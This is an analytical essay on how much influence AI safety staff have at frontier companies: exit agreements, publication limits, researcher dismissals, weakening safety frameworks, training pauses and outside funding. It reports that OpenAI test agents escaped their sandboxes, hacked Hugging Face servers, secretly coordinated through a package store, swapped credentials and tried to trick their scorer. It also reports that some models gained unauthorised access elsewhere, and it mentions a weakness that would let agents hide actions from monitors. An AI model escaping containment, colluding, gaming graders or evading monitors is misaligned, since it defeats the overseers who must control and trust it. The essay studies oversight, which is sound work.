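Safety staff can sometimes influence a company by telling others what they know, but until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made this very expensive for people who left.

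That month, Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release promising never to criticise the company. The release also forbade them from revealing that it existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this equity was worth more than everything else they owned. In two cases Vox reviewed, the company gave people only seven days to sign a long, complicated document.

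Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar powers over equity. This makes his ignorance harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

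A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. While the agreements were in force, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former safety researcher stayed silent because they were content or because they were protecting their savings. Public accounts of OpenAI's safety work from before May 2024 therefore probably contain too few complaints.

### Permission to publish

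Current employees face different limits, because they need their employer's approval to publish. Some of these limits are reasonable. A paper explaining how a company blocks attempts to misuse its model may help people get around those safeguards, and safety research often contains methods that would help a competitor.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Its sources described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which researchers had to convince several colleagues. One source said DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers and said it gave other companies a chance to fix flaws before it published them.

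A six-month delay in publishing matters more in AI than in most sciences. If a company releases a new model every three months, a paper about a flaw in one model may appear two models later, when customers and regulators have turned to newer ones.

The best-known complaint at OpenAI concerns its economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that this research was turning into advocacy. Other sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harm to jobs. The company said it had broadened the team's scope. Wired also described a memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was releasing the technology itself. AGI Readiness's economists had moved to this team, led by Ronnie Chatterji, a year earlier.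 The move preserved their jobs, but publishing bad news in the group had reportedly become harder.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company withheld a paper to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. One test would be to compare how the company treats favourable and unfavourable results that reveal the same amount of technical detail, but this would require a list of rejected papers, which only the company has.

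### The dismissals of October 2026

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were all close to the company's most sensitive safety work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of its latest models had become harder to monitor.

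The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that improved its performance but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. According to the Journal, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Their contact was Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

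The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings about monitorability. Balesni said OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

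Wang said OpenAI had told her it was for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and she says she had asked nearly a year earlier for OpenAI to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. In the full statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI also said it generally keeps employment matters private.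 It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but didn't identify them.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. The researchers' letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down AI development, and nobody has reported a wave of dismissals among them, so agreeing with the three on safety can't alone have been enough to lose a job. OpenAI's model designs are also very valuable, and even Anthropic, which has promised METR access similar to an employee's, tells its staff not to share model architectures.

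The researchers' account is plausible too. They were more active than most of the petition's signers, and at least Korbak's work required regular conversations with outsiders. A company that wanted fewer such conversations could start with them. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because OpenAI can't read them and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves.

OpenAI could show the investigation file to its board's safety committee without publishing it. The committee could check whether the company had a written policy on Signal before September, and whether it treated other employees who broke that policy the same way. A record of who else the investigators questioned, and what happened to those people, would be particularly useful.

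thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company did tell him exactly what he had done. He disputed that it was a leak and said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An explanation can embarrass an employer, but it also tells everyone else what to avoid.

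Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who don't know which conversations are forbidden risk their jobs for little gain by having any, so the safest choice is to avoid them all. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

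On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November.

OpenAI signed its agreements with the four outside assessors on 16 November, which eases the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to end such partnerships. But all three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to.

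Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove information just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what its safety staff can make public through an assessor, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

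### How a test result becomes an obligation

Staff can be free to speak without having the power to stop a test or a launch. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

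A safety framework can give such a warning more force, because it commits the company to a response before anyone knows which launch it will affect. It usually works like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold, such as giving a person with basic training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. Testers measure whether a new model has reached it.
3. If it has, the framework says how good the company's safeguards must be, for example against misuse and against theft of the model.
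4. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company delays training or release until they are.

Suppose a model reaches the biological threshold in May, its launch is due in June, and protection against theft won't be ready until August. The testers only have to show that the model reached the threshold. They don't have to persuade executives that the delay is worth two months of lost sales, because the executives accepted that cost when they adopted the framework.

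A safety team's power to delay a launch depends on the quality of its tests. Delaney and Guest warn that companies have an incentive to make evaluations too easy to pass, and that outside testers may share it if companies prefer to hire lenient ones. A safety team can therefore lose much of this power if someone else designs its tests.

It also depends on the company not changing the fourth step. The leaders who adopted a framework can change it, perhaps with their board's approval, except where a law dictates the contents. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to that model so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but any tester who had planned to object that the model wasn't secure against insiders no longer had a rule to cite.

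### New wording at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas. It said, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." The post-mitigation score was the rating after OpenAI had added safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only the high and critical levels. OpenAI could release a model with high capability once its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In practice this may be close to the old rule, which also took safeguards into account. The revision also removed persuasion, which OpenAI would instead handle through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Staff could still study persuasion, but their results no longer triggered a requirement under the framework.

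In the most important addition, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment, determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made an announcement, but the other conditions depend largely on its own judgement.

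Over several versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave itself more room to relax its safety requirements in response to rivals. In 2023 the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when it couldn't meet those requirements. It allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it had added a footnote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause.

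| Policy | If safeguards aren't ready | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | May lower requirements if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
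| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk | No exception for a rival's release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a high-capability model | May adjust requirements after a rival's high-risk release |

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors continued. The company also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with public roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

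This change is defensible if executives wouldn't have honoured the old pledge when it became expensive. In that case, the pledge falsely reassured outsiders, and a weaker promise that the company will keep is better. The risk reports may also give safety staff a regular chance to put their concerns on record.

But the new wording weakens a tester's position inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, a tester could argue for a pause by showing that the model had crossed a threshold and that the safeguards weren't ready. Safety staff are well placed to show both. Under version 3.0, someone must also establish that Anthropic has a significant lead, and the best evidence of that is sales figures and guesses about rivals' unreleased models. Safety staff have no special knowledge of these, and the executives who do are also responsible for competing with those rivals.

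### Would stopping alone make things worse?

The companies' argument is strongest when a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, withholding a second model that can give the same instructions prevents little harm. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk fits this situation well.

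The argument is weaker for accidents, because each company's model can cause its own. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the existence of equally capable models elsewhere did not reduce the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's unsafe model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has an independent 3% chance. If both release, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. If the first company stops, the chance is 3%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the rival's risk above 4.9%, for example because the rival becomes the leader and takes less care.

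That could happen, but a company using this argument should explain why it expects such a large increase. Its claim to be more careful than its rivals also needs outside evidence, because every company can believe this about itself, and they could all refuse to stop for that reason.

The length of the pause also matters. A company with a four-month lead could spend six weeks finishing a safeguard and still be ahead, but it would lose that lead in a year-long pause. Version 3.0 makes the obligation depend on having a significant lead, so it wouldn't require even a six-week delay from a company level with its rivals, although falling six weeks behind is unlikely to decide who wins. A company that holds back a release while continuing research falls less far behind than one that stops training, but it still loses sales.

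The rules can also weaken one another. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as they stay stricter than that developer's. A third company can then cite OpenAI's release as a reason to lower its requirements too. The least careful developer would then have influenced everyone's standards, even though each step may look reasonable.

Finally, the argument assumes that rivals will carry on. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work in 2026 without waiting for them, and in September both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed pacing frontier research. A pause might persuade others to follow, particularly if the company explains what it found, but it might also give them time to catch up.

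If the real obstacle to stopping is the disadvantage a company would suffer by stopping alone, the companies should want governments to be able to stop all of them together. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, claims that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would make this very difficult. By his account, the commerce secretary would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin is a critic describing a leaked draft, and a company can reasonably want protection against arbitrary orders. But if his description is accurate, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone and then proposed a law that would make it hard for the government to stop it.

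## What moves company resources towards safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for a law or for their rivals. The executives who control a safety team's budget can raise it within days, and that summer they reassigned engineers and computing power and changed launch dates. Accidents and alarming test results clearly contributed to these decisions. There is much less evidence that staff, customers, governments or investors did.

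### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using software tools. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents were working inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that included 198 no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, so they found a way onto the internet to look for answers. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

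OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, where they swapped login credentials and divided up the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied this behaviour for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents had a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

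OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board. The on-call staff advised that the test could keep running.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes it knew about, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
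- On 19 July, another alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack.

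OpenAI already had software that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it didn't run the software on these tests. It says the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though that system may be better than the one it had in July. Still, much of the problem was that too little was monitored, and executives could have expanded the monitoring by giving it more compute. They did so after the attack but apparently not after the employees' warning.

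The independent investigation can't explain why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The investigation by Wijk and her colleagues is good evidence about the agents, but most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

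### OpenAI's pauses

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let workloads back one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so the pause was narrower than some headlines suggested.

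The company held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the attack, and still had some smaller experiments on hold on 1 September (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026).

A test result also led OpenAI to slow work on a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, under its safety framework, in its new model, Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, even though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, but executives received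 the test result less than three weeks after learning of the attack, so it's hard to know whether they would have been as strict in June.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another training pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

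OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as it announced that autumn. Shelving a release costs the company sales but doesn't by itself give safety researchers any chips or staff.

Pausing a training run could, in principle, move resources towards safety work because it frees up chips. OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and used smaller runs to study how its models behaved. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes resources shifting towards safety. OpenAI doesn't say how many staff it redirected or how much of the spare compute went to alignment research. Some of the chips may have sat idle, since the new security rules kept many experiments from running.

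Those rules also affected safety researchers, because an alignment experiment that lets an advanced model run code needs the same kind of secure environment as any other. OpenAI said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which implies that some of it had been waiting. The decision that gave safety a higher priority could therefore also interrupt safety experiments for weeks.

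### Anthropic's earlier shift

Anthropic's largest known reallocation began in early April 2026, before it had disclosed an accident. Its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

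Anthropic's security team had concluded that risks were growing faster than the company's defences. The company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were using far more autonomous agents. An internal team's forecast can evidently get many people reassigned if executives accept it. OpenAI employees reportedly gave a more specific warning but received far fewer resources.

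The move was temporary. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before its members returned to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. Moving the 150 engineers was not a response to the July incidents, though it can be mistaken for one because Anthropic described both in the same post.

Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains models on, for about a month from April. It had been adding tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and brought them back only after fixing them.

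Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. It then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search that found these incidents. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later, and that the earliest incident had gone undetected since April. An accident at one company can therefore lead another to move resources towards safety work, at least when the first publishes enough for the second to recognise the problem.

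### Staff bargaining power

In July 2026, employees also pressured the companies through an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic wrote in August that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had recently signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, which was evidently this one. The petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed was probably the same letter.

The letter's effect on budgets is hard to find. It appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI attributed its pauses to the attack and to Astra. The letter's main demand was for companies to coordinate, which a company could support without giving its safety team more compute. At Anthropic, some of the people who set budgets signed the letter, so it was only partly pressure from staff on leadership. The letter may have made it easier for Altman and Amodei to endorse pacing in September,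 since they knew many of their employees would approve.

Employees could still have influence, because few people know how to train the most advanced models or test them for misbehaviour. Suppose twenty researchers who understand a company's monitoring system say they will leave unless the system covers all internal tests. Replacing them might take most of a year, and some would probably join a rival. Their managers would then have a reason to pay for the monitoring even if they thought the researchers were exaggerating the danger. Josh Engels, who left DeepMind in August, had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a threat to leave is believable.

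Researchers who gain leverage by threatening to resign lose most of it once they leave. Jan Leike could criticise OpenAI in public after he resigned in 2024, but he no longer had any work to withhold, and his criticism didn't restore his team. Former employees can still talk to reporters and lawmakers, but they can no longer see how the company allocates compute, and their knowledge of its newest models soon goes out of date.

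Safety researchers who resign one at a time put less pressure on a company than a group that threatens to leave together, because the company can absorb separate departures more easily. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the safety researchers who quit OpenAI in 2024 had been individually giving up. OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had together in November 2023, when their revolt helped to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive, but they did not use that power to get more resources for safety work.

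Employees could lose some of this power through fear or automation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers reportedly frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI says Astra can already do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, according to ThePrint. If models take over more of the research, a walkout would harm a company less, although the company may still need experienced people to judge whether those models are safe.

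### Customers, governments and investors

The revenue figures published in August don't show whether OpenAI lost customers because of the attack. ThePrint put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at roughly $40 billion, but Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own, nine days after OpenAI. OpenAI said the attack hadn't affected customer data or how its products worked, so most customers had little direct reason to leave. Cancelled contracts, or customers demanding new safeguards before renewing, would be better evidence.

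Casar and other members of Congress questioned Anthropic on 10 August, and on 2 September he called its answers insufficient. He asked whether the company would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished an independent review. By then Anthropic had already restarted most of its reinforcement learning. His questions may have encouraged it to publish more, but they can't have caused the pauses that came before them.

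The White House, by contrast, discouraged slowing down. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, and in September President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". California's lawsuit gives OpenAI a legal reason to be careful, but that motive is hard to separate from the fear of another accident.

The influence of investors is even harder to assess. Anthropic still filed to go public in October, after the July incidents, though the incidents may have affected the timing or the price investors will pay. OpenAI was preparing its own listing during the pauses. A company in that position wants to avoid another disaster, but it also wants new products and growing sales. Altman told Time that safety was "more important than any company's momentum", according to ThePrint. OpenAI was delaying a release at the time, which makes the remark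 more credible than it would have been a year earlier, but the delay is weak evidence of what investors wanted.

### Research or controls

Most of the resources went into security and into controls on running models. The table shows what each change mainly supported and how long it lasted.

| Change | Main use | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | Securing research systems, wider monitoring | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
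| OpenAI's monitoring rules | Detecting and stopping misbehaviour | Continuing requirement from August |
| OpenAI's changes to alignment training | Correcting behaviour seen in the attack | Built into the training of later models |
| OpenAI's September pause | Blocking internet access, testing defences | About six days |
| Anthropic's effort from April | Security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer |
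| Anthropic's summer pause in riskier training | Detecting escapes from test environments | Several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August |

Monitoring is the only item with an estimate of the compute it takes. OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered, meaning the compute that models use as they work. This differs from the 20% that OpenAI promised for superintelligence alignment in 2023, because alignment researchers can't use the monitors' compute to test new ideas. Monitoring may even reduce the compute a research team has for experiments. If a team had a fixed 120 units, all for work that needs monitoring, and had to run the monitors itself, it would have about 100 units for experiments and 20 for the monitors.

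Monitoring has a financial advantage over research because its compute grows in proportion to the work being monitored, without anyone having to argue for the increase. An alignment team has to ask for more resources as the company grows. Executives could abolish the monitoring rule, but while it remains in place, it protects spending on monitoring better than the 2023 pledge protected spending on Superalignment.

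The new rules also gave safety staff more authority. In June, on-call responders let a suspicious test continue. Under the August rules, if the most serious kind of alert goes off and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it. This authority may matter more than the extra compute, provided managers support people who stop an expensive run over a false alarm.

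Some of the money went to alignment. OpenAI began building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible. It also ran a test modelled on the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and a model that does well on a test based on the last accident can still fail in a new way.

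According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the methods behind these improvements were in development well before the attack, so the company responded mostly by applying existing research. A company that funded alignment research only after accidents would have had less to apply.

Anthropic produced something closer to new research. It built another "model organism" of misalignment by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then placed it in simulations of that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. Anthropic had long worried about cheating in training, but a public accident made the question urgent for the business. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe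 from its checks before release, and called the field "unsettled science".

OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its systems after July, but a research model still got onto the internet in September. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI may need to keep spending at this level for as long as its models keep improving, even after months without an accident.

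OpenAI's safety-related pauses came in the same months as its reorganisation of safety staff and the dispute over whether it had disbanded its Preparedness team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an automated summary of press coverage, treats the reported closure as a sign of weaker oversight. In August, Mia Glaese, who had taken charge of the safety teams the month before, said of the paused work, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," Forkast reported.

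OpenAI's organisation chart that summer suggested that the company was cutting back on safety, while the pauses and the monitoring bill suggested the opposite. Both could be true of different kinds of work. An engineer securing a test environment had more support than ever, but a researcher with a three-year alignment project may have had a new manager, a stalled experiment and no more compute than before.

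## How externally funded safety research is exposed

Safety researchers who don't want to depend on a frontier company's priorities can seek funding from philanthropists, governments or companies that pay outside researchers. These funders' priorities also change, but for different reasons, such as a donor losing a fortune or a minister losing an election.

### Researchers and money inside and outside the companies

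Nobody has a reliable count of AI safety researchers. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time workers in technical research and about 500 in fields such as policy and governance. Its compiler found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety.

By this count, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together they made up 90 of the 620 people at active organisations, or about 15%. The real share inside companies is probably much higher. Zico Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, and the responsibility team that Google moved in 2026 had about 90 members. With Kolter's figure for OpenAI and those 90 people added to Google's total, the companies' share is about 41%.

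That calculation mixes dates and definitions, since Kolter's 200 include people who build guardrails for chatbots. The outside figures are also unreliable. The list includes one organisation twice, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it listed 10 people at his centre when he would have said 18, and that it left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, too few for the whole field by the 2025 count but about right for the companies.

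Outside money is easier to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million in grants for 2025 and about $1.85 billion in expected grants for 2026. Manifund, the charitable funding platform that compiled the list, is also one of the funders. Many of the figures are guesses from public information. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another, and the largest figure for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

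Companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. If OpenAI's 200 safety staff cost an average of $500,000 each per year, which is only an assumption, their pay would total $100 million a year. Including chips and the other companies, total internal safety spending could easily have matched the philanthropic total for 2025.

### Philanthropic grants

A philanthropic grant funds a researcher for a stated purpose and period. During that period, the funder can't reassign her to a product launch. When the grant ends, she has to find new funding, and the funder may have changed its mind about which research matters.

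Funding periods vary a lot. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in unrestricted funding over three years. It gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. BlueDot's own grants for new projects last only six to twelve months, so a recipient may have to start looking for more money soon after starting work.

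Coefficient Giving accounted for $409 million of the 2025 total, or about 72%. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. If Coefficient Giving had cut its grants by 40% that year, every other funder on the list would have had to double its own to fill the gap. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026.

The field depends on fewer donors than the number of funding organisations suggests. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, provided the other $34 million. Both men are among the main donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. A researcher who wins grants from three of these organisations may still depend largely on two donors.

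The smaller funds can shrink or close, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, but its public database lists only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026 after nine years, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, businesses and policy-related projects. The closure was orderly because the fund set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and its parent organisation opened a new fund in its place.

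A promised grant can disappear much faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its recommendations on 30 September 2026 and withdrew one of them, to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, on 3 October, saying it had since learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable. It had already paid him an earlier grant but cancelled the rest. Researchers outside the companies can also lose money over what they say in public, although this was one grant among more than a hundred.

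### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The worst sudden loss of philanthropic money came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the Future Fund, which supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund opened that February and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, only part of which was for AI, and that it was likely to make another $25 million soon.

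The fund's staff resigned as FTX failed and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants. ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters report, said that some researchers at top universities never received their money, while others were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to.

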